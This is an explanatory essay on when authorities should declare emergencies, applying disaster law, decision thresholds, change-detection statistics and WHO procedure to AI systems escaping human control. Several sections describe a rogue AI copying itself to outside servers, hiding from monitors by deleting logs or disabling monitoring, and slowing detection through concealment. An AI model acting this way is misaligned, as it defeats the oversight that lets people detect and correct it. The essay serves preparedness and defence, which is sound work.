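# When to declare an emergency: thresholds, the cost of waiting for certainty, and the case of rogue AI

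## What does declaring an emergency change?

An emergency declaration is a formal finding, by a body with the authority to make it, that ordinary procedures are no longer enough to deal with an event. Governments declare emergencies over hurricanes, epidemics and attacks, and the declaration usually has legal effects. It may release money, give officials powers they do not normally have, or put one agency in charge of the rest. A single event can lead to several declarations. In the United States, the Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on January 31, 2020. On March 13, President Trump declared a national emergency under one statute and a separate emergency under a disaster-relief statute, and he later added major disaster declarations for a number of states. *Emergency Authorities Under the National Emergencies Act* (Elsea, Sykes and colleagues,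 2020), a guide for Congress, lists the powers that each type of declaration makes available.

Researchers and officials now ask whether there should be a similar finding that an AI system has escaped human control and that the usual responses to a faulty product or a cybercrime will not bring it back under control. Most of the vocabulary for that discussion comes from disaster law and public health, so it is easier to start there.

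### Detecting, notifying, declaring, responding

People often treat four separate steps as one. First, someone detects an event, such as when a doctor sees an unusual case of pneumonia or an engineer finds a program running on a server where nobody started it. Someone then notifies an authority, often because a law requires it. The authority declares an emergency or decides not to. Finally, someone with the power to do so orders a response, such as closing a border or disconnecting a data centre.

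Different people usually take these steps, and each step requires a different amount of evidence. Notification takes little effort, so it normally requires less evidence. If a company had to report only confirmed emergencies, it would in effect decide privately whether to declare one, despite having a stake in the decision.

Writing on AI incidents tends to skip the step of declaring an emergency. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts earlier work into detection, verification, response and recovery, a sequence close to standard US guidance for computer-security incidents. Verification establishes what is happening, but not who may declare an emergency or what becomes lawful once they do. This hardly matters when a company is cleaning up its own network, since the same managers verify and respond, but it matters a great deal when the response would affect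 other people's networks or power supply. Gruetzemacher does say that preparing the stronger measures requires authorisation at the level of national security.

Officials may declare an emergency and still be unable to respond to it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Officials might not know where the hardware was, and on-site backup power could keep it running anyway. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

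### What the declaration itself does

The most concrete effects are money and staff. MACPAC's *Federal emergency authorities*, an overview from a body that advises Congress on public health insurance, lists the powers the health secretary gains by declaring a public health emergency. These include making grants, signing contracts, assigning temporary personnel and drawing on a dedicated fund. The declaration lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can extend it. Under the Stafford Act, the main US disaster-relief law, a declaration brings federal money to the states and puts the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of coordinating relief. For COVID-19, states received a 75 percent federal match for disaster-related costs.

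MACPAC notes that a declaration under the National Emergencies Act confers no specific power by itself. The President has to name the other statutes he is invoking, and Elsea and colleagues counted 117 sections of the US Code that such a declaration could activate. Congress wrote those powers for the emergencies it had in mind at the time, which is a limitation when the threat is new. For example, if no statute allows an official to order a cloud-computing company to suspend its customers' work, declaring a national emergency will not create that power.

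Declarations can also settle who works with whom, and on what terms. Britain's police, fire and ambulance services share a doctrine, known as JESIP, that defines a "major incident" as an event with serious consequences that requires special arrangements by one or more of them. Even low-ranking responders can declare one. NFCC's *Major incidents baseline for pre review research 2022* (2023), draft guidance from Britain's fire chiefs, says that whoever might be first on the scene should be able to declare a major incident and should understand the benefits of doing so early. Presumably this is tolerable because standing down again causes little disruption.

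Some declarations serve only as warnings. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a public health emergency of international concern, governments do not have to follow its recommendations, and much of the declaration's effect comes from the attention it gets.

### False alarms, misses and delay

An authority deciding whether to declare an emergency can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a declaration over an event that turns out not to be the emergency officials thought it was. A miss is an emergency that officials declare too late for the response to do much good, or never declare at all. A short delay may be harmless, or even useful if better evidence arrives in the meantime, but a long enough delay is a miss.

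False alarms cause disruption, damage credibility, and can be hard to undo. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly to end perpetual emergencies, and a declaration under it lapses after a year unless the President renews it. But presidents do renew them, and in July 2020 Elsea and colleagues reported 36 national emergencies in effect, some decades old.

The harm from delay depends on whether the threat spreads. When a building collapses, delay endangers the people trapped under it, but the collapse doesn't spread to other towns. Suppose instead that a threat copies itself, starting on *N* machines and doubling every *d* days, and that responders can clean at most *K* machines. They have *d* × log₂(*K*/*N*) days before it exceeds their capacity. If it starts on ten machines and doubles daily, and responders can clean 1,000, they have about 6.6 days. Waiting a week multiplies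 the number of affected machines by 128. Doubling the responders' capacity gives them one more day.

Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of easy targets, so this formula overestimates the later stages. It fits best in the first days, when there is the least evidence.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the President's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and had spread through systems worldwide. Many participants thought that an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The exercises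 suggest that people with relevant experience would see few good options if AI agents spread that fast. They are not evidence of how fast a real system would spread, because the designers wrote the spread into the scenario.

### Where the threshold sits

A threshold is the level of evidence or severity at which a rule requires or permits escalation to a higher authority or a stronger response. Thresholds differ in what they measure.

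The Stafford Act allows two kinds of declaration, with different tests. A "major disaster" is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion, that causes significant damage, so the test is harm already done. An "emergency" requires no damage, only expected harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Declarations of Emergency for COVID-19* reproduces the statutory definition, which covers any occasion when the President determines that states need federal help to save lives or to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". Another note from the Service gives the standard example, which is that the President can declare an emergency before a hurricane makes landfall. This works for hurricanes because forecasters can track the storm and have a long record of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record for escaped AI systems.

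A rule can also name a type of event, whatever its size, instead of requiring an estimate of harm. The International Health Regulations, which bind states to report health threats to the WHO, require notification of even one case of smallpox. Smallpox no longer circulates, so a single case would mean that something had already gone badly wrong. The equivalent for AI might be a model that copies itself to a computer its developer does not control. Such a condition is a pre-harm trigger, meaning that it requires escalation before anyone has confirmed any harm. People can check it quickly without a forecast, but it will sometimes go off over trivial cases.

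Scales often mix these tests. In the five warning levels of the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, level 3 requires only that incidents in real use show a consistent pattern across different deployments. Measurable harm appears at level 4, beside signs such as strategic concealment. By level 5 corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. That is a reasonable way to rank warnings, but an authority that waited for level 5 before declaring an emergency would have waited too long. (The US government's severity scale for cyber incidents similarly ties each level to a degree of seriousness.)

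Thresholds also differ in how much judgement they leave to officials. An automatic trigger takes effect once a measurement crosses a line. Gruetzemacher's examples are trading halts in a falling stock market and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. At the other extreme, the National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency", so the President decides what counts as one.

Gruetzemacher favours automatic circuit-breakers for AI accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can supervise, because disconnecting the agents stops the trouble. An AI that is deliberately working against its controllers would adapt to a fixed rule, so for that case he prefers a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise one by one. This reasoning seems right, but officials may not know at the outset which case they are facing, and some incidents could unfold faster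 than people can make decisions. These are reasons to make the early, easily reversible measures automatic in both cases.

### Loss of control and rogue AI

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) defines loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with results that are unintended and could be catastrophic. Such an AI can do many kinds of task without a person directing each step. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) calls the system responsible for a loss-of-control event a rogue AI. In practice, a rogue AI acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. An AI can be rogue without malice or any other particular motive.

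Other definitions are narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as having "no clear path to regaining control", and says current AI capabilities are still insufficient for that. Gruetzemacher uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible.

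The choice of definition can affect when officials are able to declare an emergency. If loss of control means that there is no clear way to regain it, officials may be unable to establish that until they have tried the obvious methods and failed. RAND's definition requires only that oversight has failed, so an authority could apply it while recovery was still fairly easy. But it also covers more events, including some that would have ended on their own.

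A definition can also be too broad to be very useful. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, quote a US Senate bill under which loss of control includes an AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. Read literally, that covers many ordinary bugs. The researchers found no agreed definition in the AI literature, and none in aviation, defence or nuclear power that would transfer to AI. They worry that this vagueness will lead to both false alarms and missed early warnings.

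Their own proposal grades events by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A declaration would mostly be useful in the bounded range, or just before an event reaches it, because declaring an emergency over a deviation would probably be a false alarm and nobody would be left to declare one after a strict loss of control.

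The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats loss of control separately from two more familiar problems: misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm, and ordinary failure, where a system works badly, for instance by writing faulty code. In both of those cases, an authority can act against whoever controls the system. Police can arrest the person who misuses it, and a regulator can tell a company to switch off a defective one. A rogue AI may have a legal owner, but ordering the owner to stop it achieves nothing if the owner can't. These categories can overlap, since someone could deliberately release an agent that nobody, including that person, can recall.

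In the RAND exercises, the response participants wanted depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. Those who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If the culprits were terrorists, participants wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. A government cannot easily mobilise against a country while asking for its help, so participants put great weight on finding the agents' origin or owner. Smith and colleagues also recorded some measures that participants thought worth taking whoever was responsible, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A declaration that authorised only measures like these would not have to wait until the government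 knew who was responsible.

In a RAND report, Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating risks, and that there were "no clear thresholds" for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. There was also no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. They also warned that containment might fail if a system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They mainly recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, that developers write and rehearse escalation protocols, and that governments consider mandatory reporting.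 Those steps would help with detection and notification, but they don't settle how much evidence should be enough to declare an emergency.

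## How sure should an authority be before it declares?

How much evidence an authority should demand depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how much harm would come from missing a real emergency. If a false alarm would do little harm and a miss would be terrible, the authority should declare an emergency even when the threat is probably not real. Doctors face the same problem when deciding whether to treat someone who may not be ill, and they worked out much of the arithmetic.

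### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, and *F* the cost of declaring an emergency over a threat that isn't. Let *B* be the harm that officials avoid by acting now if the threat is real, after subtracting what the response costs. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, since the authority pays for a false alarm only if there was no real threat. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *B*. So declaring is the cheaper choice when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

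*p* > *F* / (*F* + *B*)

Suppose a false alarm would cost $2 billion and acting now against a real threat would avoid $38 billion of harm. The threshold is then 2/(2 + 38), or 5 percent. An authority that declared twenty emergencies at 5 percent confidence could expect to break even, because nineteen would be false alarms costing $38 billion in total and one would be a real emergency in which it avoided $38 billion of harm.

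Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, gets the same formula for medicine, replacing *F* with the cost of treating a healthy person and *B* with the cost of failing to treat a sick one. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Officials therefore need to decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss (nineteen in this example), but they don't need to put a dollar value on lives. An authority that insists on being 90 percent sure in effect treats a false alarm as nine times as bad as a miss, which would be hard to defend for a threat that spreads.

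### When it pays to wait

The formula assumes that officials must declare now or never. Usually they can also wait for better evidence, in which case the relevant harm is only what the delay adds.

Suppose a threat is 20 percent likely to be real, and officials will know for certain tomorrow. A false alarm would cost $2 billion. A real threat would do $5 billion of harm if officials stop it today. If the harm doubles daily, stopping it tomorrow would mean $10 billion of harm, so waiting would add $5 billion. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion. Waiting also avoids an 80 percent chance of a false alarm, which saves an expected 0.8 × $2 billion = $1.6 billion. Officials should wait because the expected saving is larger than the expected cost.

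If the harm doubles twice a day, it reaches 20 by tomorrow, so waiting adds 15. The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 15 = 3.0, and waiting still saves only 1.6, so the authority should declare today on the same evidence.

The same formula, with the added harm in place of *B*, gives a break-even probability of 2/(2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 29 percent, for one doubling a day, and 2/(2 + 15) = 2/17, or about 12 percent, for two doublings. So officials need an early estimate of how fast a threat is growing about as much as they need an estimate of whether it is real.

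The example favors waiting over declaring. It assumes that the answer is conclusive, costs nothing and arrives on time, and that the response will work as well tomorrow as today. It also counts the full losses from a false alarm, even though officials would learn the truth a day later and could stand down.

In practice, tests rarely give conclusive answers. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease, for cases where a diagnostic test can be wrong or do harm. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result could change the decision.

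An overnight wait works like a test. Suppose tomorrow's answer overlooks 10 percent of real threats and wrongly confirms 10 percent of harmless events, and that a threat which nobody stops does 40 of harm, or 35 more than one stopped today. With one doubling a day, waiting now has an expected cost of:

*p* × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 35) + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 2

At 20 percent this comes to 1.76, against 1.6 for declaring today. The authority should therefore declare today, although it should wait if the test were conclusive. It should ignore the event below about 0.7 percent, wait between 0.7 and 18 percent, and declare at once above 18 percent. Even a fairly good test justifies much less waiting than a perfect one, because some of the threats it misses go on to do their full damage.

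### Evidence that arrives a little at a time

Evidence tends to arrive gradually, and officials have to decide each day whether they have enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a procedure for this in the 1940s, for wartime quality control. For each new observation, the authority estimates how many times more likely it would be if the threat were real than if it were not, then adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running total, measured in nats. An observation that is twice as likely under a real threat adds about 0.7 nats, and one that is half as likely subtracts the same amount. The authority declares an emergency if the total reaches an upper threshold and dismisses the threat if it falls to a lower one. For a 1 percent risk of a false alarm and a 10 percent risk of a miss, Wald's approximate thresholds are +4.5 and −2.3 nats.

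Wald's test suits a threat that is either present from the start or absent throughout, but an attack on a computer network may begin at any time. After a quiet year, the running total would be so far below zero that a real attack could go on for a long time before the total recovered. In the 1950s the British statistician E. S. Page fixed this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, a method called CUSUM, for "cumulative sum". *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) describes an equivalent rule, which is to find the past moment since which the evidence of a threat is strongest and raise the alarm once that evidence reaches a fixed threshold.

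A higher line means fewer false alarms and longer delays. Gary Lorden established the exchange rate in 1971. He measured false alarms by the average time between them when nothing is wrong, and delay by its expected length in the worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, credits him with the first proof that Page's method is close to the best possible on these terms when false alarms are rare. In that case:

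delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / information gained per day

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the result to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and explains the formula this way. Keeping false alarms down to one in every *T* observations requires ln(*T*) nats of evidence before raising an alarm, and each observation after the change supplies a limited number of nats on average.

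Suppose monitoring yields 0.5 nats a day once a threat has begun. If the authority tolerates one false alarm per 1,000 days, it needs about 6.9 nats, which takes about 14 days. If it tolerates one per 100 days, it needs 4.6 nats and about 9 days. For a threat that starts on ten machines and doubles every two days, the differences look like this:

| Average time between false alarms | Delay before the alarm | Growth during the delay | Machines affected |
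|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 9.2 days | 24-fold | about 240 |
| 1,000 days | 13.8 days | 120-fold | about 1,200 |
| 10,000 days | 18.4 days | 590-fold | about 5,900 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms makes the threat nearly five times as large by the time officials declare an emergency. Officials who can clean at most 1,000 machines can still contain the threat if they accept a false alarm every hundred days or so, but not if they accept one only every three years. If the threat doubled daily, the same tenfold cut would make it 24 times as large.

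Better monitoring helps more than any choice of threshold. If monitoring provided 1 nat of evidence a day instead of 0.5, an authority could limit false alarms to one per 1,000 days and still detect the threat in about a week, with roughly 110 machines affected.

These figures are rough. The formula assumes that evidence arrives at a constant average rate, but a spreading threat probably leaves more traces as it grows, so the longer delays in the table are likely too long. The formula also assumes that analysts know what the data look like with and without a threat. In the hallucination study, researchers could estimate both patterns from labelled examples, and they got about 3.5 nats for each token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody has comparable labelled examples of escaped AI systems, so the figure of 0.5 nats a day for them is only an illustration.

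### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

So far *F* has been a fixed sum, but a false alarm may also weaken the response to the next real emergency, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The example with a 5 percent threshold shows how much this could matter, assuming that another emergency of the same size is certain to follow. If a false alarm made the next response 5 percent less effective, that would add $1.9 billion to *F* and raise the threshold to about 9 percent. If it made the next response 20 percent less effective, the threshold would rise to about 20 percent.

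Most of the field evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, controlling for other characteristics of the storms and places. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries were 14 to 32 percent higher. That is a large effect, but they had no data on whether people had taken shelter.

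For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households in counties that had just had a tornado or a warning. They completed 804 interviews about 17 events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. When the regression results are converted to odds, a ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm ratio is associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any action and about 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

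This is harder to interpret because about 65 percent of the respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, although most of these areas had false alarm ratios above 50 percent. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict the perceived one, and the perceived one did not predict what people did. If residents weren't aware of the false alarms, it is unclear how those alarms changed their behaviour. Perhaps people react to experiences that they don't report as false alarms, or these counties differ in some other way. The survey's response rate was also only 11 percent, and Trainor and colleagues urged "significant caution".

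The largest of these surveys found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) combined four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States with official records for their counties. Neither the actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action, and people who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. However, the average county in the sample had a false alarm ratio of about 87 percent, and nearly a third of respondents lived where every recorded warning had been false. With so few respondents in places with accurate warnings, the surveys may have been unlikely to detect a benefit from accuracy.

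Surveys of intentions are also limited because people may not do what they expect to do. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that residents who thought their warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those with less trust were less inclined to take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning.

Experiments can settle cause and effect better, though with much lower stakes. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. According to a press release on the experiment, InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, there were 354 participants, and those who got 38 false recommendations out of 56 followed the advice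 less than those who got 29 out of 45. The effect was moderate, and reducing false alarms slightly below the usual level made no significant difference.

Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, randomly assigned people in Britain to different forecasting systems in an online game. Over nine rounds, one group had a false alarm about 48 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the group with accurate forecasts. In the tenth round, the people who had seen more false alarms spent less on protection after a warning. A third group, whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons, spent more on protection whether or not a warning came. The probability stated in the forecast had a much larger effect on spending than either kind of error.

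Taken together, these studies make a modest cry-wolf effect likely, but they don't establish its size outside the laboratory. Results about tornadoes also may not carry over to rare emergencies. JungKyu Rhys Lim, who led the survey that found no effect, told Nautilus that reactions to tornado warnings where people are used to them may be a poor guide to reactions to an unprecedented dam breach. The Nautilus article, *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State whose dam-failure siren went off by mistake eight times in four years. The mayor said he drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. One town is weak evidence, and these alarms were accidents (a crew working on the system set off the first one) rather than reasonable judgements by officials that turned out wrong. Still, a body that repeatedly declared AI emergencies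 for no good reason might well find its warnings ignored too.

People can also come to respond less to accurate warnings. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) tracked how 17 million mobile devices moved after more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People responded quickly at first, but much less as the war went on. The decline was similar whether a place had had few or many recent false alarms, but it was steeper where people had recently spent longer under alert. The researchers estimate that keeping up the initial response would have prevented 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later months. If time spent under alert causes the decline, an authority should worry about how long its declarations last as well as how often they are wrong.

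An authority can reduce the damage by stating how sure it is. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, giving participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and compliance more than lowering the false alarm rate did. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a study that used a similar game, found that recommendations alone were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities, and that combining the two captured most of the benefits of each. A declaration that gives a 10 percent chance of a real threat, and explains why that is enough to act, isn't discredited when the threat turns out not to be real. Officials would have to be willing to publish such a number.

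### What if nobody knows the probability?

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows *p* for events with so few precedents, and that experts may disagree about it by a factor of ten or more.

This is less damaging than it sounds, because officials only need to know whether *p* is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 5 percent and reasonable estimates run from 10 to 40 percent, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they run from 1 to 40 percent, it does, and officials should look for the evidence that would narrow the range fastest. They can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate *p*, because an authority that knows the costs and decides not to declare is acting as if *p* were below the threshold.

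Page's and Lorden's methods avoid part of the difficulty because they don't require an authority to decide how likely an AI escape is this year. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined without a probability distribution for the time at which a change begins, so statisticians use the average time between false alarms instead. An authority can choose that average, but it still has to know how often harmless events produce the same signs as an escape.

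How often a warning sign appears in harmless incidents can determine whether it justifies a declaration. Suppose one suspicious incident in 1,000 is a real escape, and a warning sign appears in 90 percent of real escapes and 2 percent of harmless incidents. After seeing the sign, officials should put the probability of a real escape at about 4 percent, just short of the 5 percent threshold. If the sign appeared in only 0.2 percent of harmless incidents, the probability would be about 31 percent. Officials should therefore find out how often a sign, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, appears in harmless incidents before they use it to trigger a declaration.

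### What if the possible loss has no limit?

As *B* grows, the threshold falls towards zero. If a rogue AI might kill everyone, and officials put no upper limit on how bad that would be, any probability above zero would justify a declaration. They would have to declare an emergency over every rumour, and the rule would no longer help them distinguish between cases.

Part of the answer is that *B* is the harm a declaration would *avoid*, which may be far smaller than the harm at stake. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $38 trillion, but declaring now has only a one in 1,000 chance of preventing it. Then *B* is $38 billion, and with *F* at $2 billion the threshold is again 5 percent. This matters for rogue AI because Colgan and colleagues concluded that US officials couldn't cut an escaped system's power both quickly and lawfully. Preparing a workable response raises *B*, which makes it reasonable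 to declare on weaker evidence.

Drastic responses can also have catastrophic results. A government that disconnected large parts of the internet or the power grid would endanger hospitals and water supplies, and one that struck data centres abroad might start a war. If officials count the remote disasters that inaction might allow, they also have to count those that a response might cause, and then *F* has no obvious limit either. This doesn't give a precise threshold, but it does rule out the argument that large stakes justify anything. A sensible rule is to require some specific evidence about the event at hand before giving much weight to the size of the possible loss, because people can imagine unlimited losses from almost anything.

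### Precaution and its victims

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to deal with serious threats under uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version fits the threshold rule well because it doesn't require certainty and the term "cost-effective" accounts for the cost of acting. However, it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

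Under stronger versions of the precautionary principle, people should not go ahead with an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that these versions are paralysing, because regulating a risk usually creates other risks, so they forbid both acting and not acting. People escape this contradiction only by attending to some dangers and overlooking others.

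Emergency warnings can also cause harm. During the 2023 Maui wildfires, officials did not sound the island's sirens, partly because they feared residents would take them as a signal to head into the hills, towards greater danger. Many people never received the phone alerts officials sent instead. In the first Carnation false alarm, residents who believed a wave was coming sat in traffic jams, and one drove down the wrong side of the road. False alarms harm particular people, and that harm is easy to overlook when everyone is thinking about the disaster.

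The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006. He argued that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case when three conditions hold: there are no reliable probabilities, the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the alternatives have realistic outcomes that are unacceptable. These conditions could plausibly support cheap protective measures against a rogue AI. They don't clearly support shutting down a country's computing, which has unacceptable outcomes of its own.

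### Threats that hide

Waiting is valuable only if officials learn something while they wait. Unlike a burst pipe, an AI system that pursued its own aims might try to look normal, so a day without visible problems would be little evidence that nothing was wrong.

Lorden's formula shows how much concealment can delay detection. The information gained per day depends on how different the data look with and without a threat. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) notes in its problem setup that this information is zero only if the data look identical. If concealment cuts the rate from 0.5 nats a day to 0.1, detecting the threat takes 69 days instead of 14, at a false alarm rate of one per 1,000 days.

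Concealment also narrows the range in which waiting makes sense. In the earlier example with an imperfect overnight test, the authority should wait if *p* is between 0.7 and 18 percent. If the threat hides well enough that the test misses it half the time instead of a tenth of the time, that range shrinks to between 1.3 and 8 percent. The authority should then declare without waiting for the test if *p* is above 8 percent.

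This reasoning becomes dangerous if officials treat silence as proof of skilful concealment, because nothing could then show them to be wrong and they would keep a false alarm going forever. Silence should lower *p* a little if a real threat is even slightly more likely than a harmless system to show signs of trouble, and otherwise it should leave *p* unchanged. Positive evidence of hiding, such as deleted logs or disabled monitoring software, should raise *p*. Officials can also recover some of the hidden information, for instance by checking hardware that the suspect system couldn't have altered.

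### A lower bar for steps that officials can undo

In practice an authority can take some measures early and hold others back, and much of the difficulty comes from treating a declaration as an all-or-nothing choice. Each measure has its own false-alarm cost and its own benefit. The invented figures below divide the same $38 billion of avoidable harm among the measures. The benefit in each row is what that measure adds to the ones above it.

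| Step | Cost if the threat isn't real | Extra harm avoided if it is | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call in response teams and preserve logs | $0.01 billion | $2 billion | 0.5% |
| Isolate suspect data centres for a day | $0.2 billion | $10 billion | 2% |
| Shut down computing across a region | $20 billion | $26 billion | 43% |

No single threshold suits every step. An authority that used 43 percent for everything would take the early, less disruptive steps far too late, and one that used 2 percent would shut down a region's computing over events that were almost certainly harmless. The threshold for the drastic step should also rise if the early steps work well, because they leave less harm for it to prevent.

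Reversible steps can also keep a threat from growing while evidence comes in. In the first waiting example, the authority faced a 20 percent chance of a real threat, with harm doubling daily. The expected loss was 1.0 from waiting and 1.6 from declaring. Suppose the authority could instead isolate the suspect machines overnight, at a loss of 0.3, and stop the threat from growing until the answer arrived. Isolation would then be the best choice for any *p* between 6 and 85 percent. Even if it prevented only half of the added harm, the total expected loss would be 0.8, still lower than for waiting or declaring. So where a good holding measure exists, officials hardly need to know *p* in the early hours.

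Irreversible steps should have a higher threshold for the same reason. Once officials have destroyed hardware or deleted a model, evidence that they were mistaken comes too late to help. But letting a threat spread can also be irreversible, since nobody can recall a model that has copied itself to thousands of unknown computers. The case for holding back is strong only when officials can still act effectively later.

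Some measures are also harder to reverse than they look. Officials may find it easier to start a temporary measure than to end it, as the number of old national emergencies still in effect in the United States suggests. Isolating machines might alert a hidden AI system, which could respond by spreading faster. If the authority announces every small step, the public may tire of the announcements, as Ukrainians seem to have tired of long alerts. It would help to take the least disruptive steps quietly and to have them lapse after a day or two unless there is new evidence for continuing them.

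## How does the World Health Organization decide to declare a global emergency?

Nobody at the World Health Organization calculates a break-even probability before declaring an emergency. Its rules, the International Health Regulations (IHR), define an emergency in words, and one official, the WHO's Director-General, decides whether an event fits the definition. If it does, the Director-General declares a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. (People pronounce it "fake", and in 2021 a review committee suggested finding a different acronym.)

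### What states have to report

The process normally starts with a national government. When something unusual happens on its territory, officials go through four questions in Annex 2 of the IHR:

- Does the event have a serious effect on public health?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real chance that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real chance that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it?

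If the answer to at least two of the four questions is yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. This is a fairly low bar, since an event that is unexpected and likely to spread meets it even if it isn't serious. But the state answers the questions itself, and it has a reason to avoid answering yes to the fourth, because notifying the WHO may bring on the restrictions it fears. The 24 hours also run from the assessment, so a government that is slow to assess an event can report it late without missing the deadline.

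For a few diseases, governments have no such discretion and must report even one case. *Global Public Health Security*, an account of the revised rules, lists smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS.

The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them, but this can be slow. According to Devex's *Could a mid-alert system work for health emergencies?* (2021), China took more than a week to confirm the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan to the WHO, while a notice from the city's health commission was already circulating online. The 2021 review committee recommended that when a government doesn't respond, the WHO should share unverified information that is already public and suggests a significant risk.

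### How the Director-General decides

Article 1 of the International Health Regulations (IHR) defines a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as an extraordinary event that constitutes a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and that potentially requires a coordinated international response. These are usually counted as three criteria. Because the event only has to "potentially" require a coordinated response, the Director-General doesn't have to show that national responses have already failed.

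Article 12 requires the Director-General to consider information from the affected state, the Annex 2 questions, the advice of an Emergency Committee, scientific evidence, and "other relevant information". The Director-General must also assess the risk to human health, the risk of international spread, and the risk of interference with international traffic. The article doesn't assign weights to these factors.

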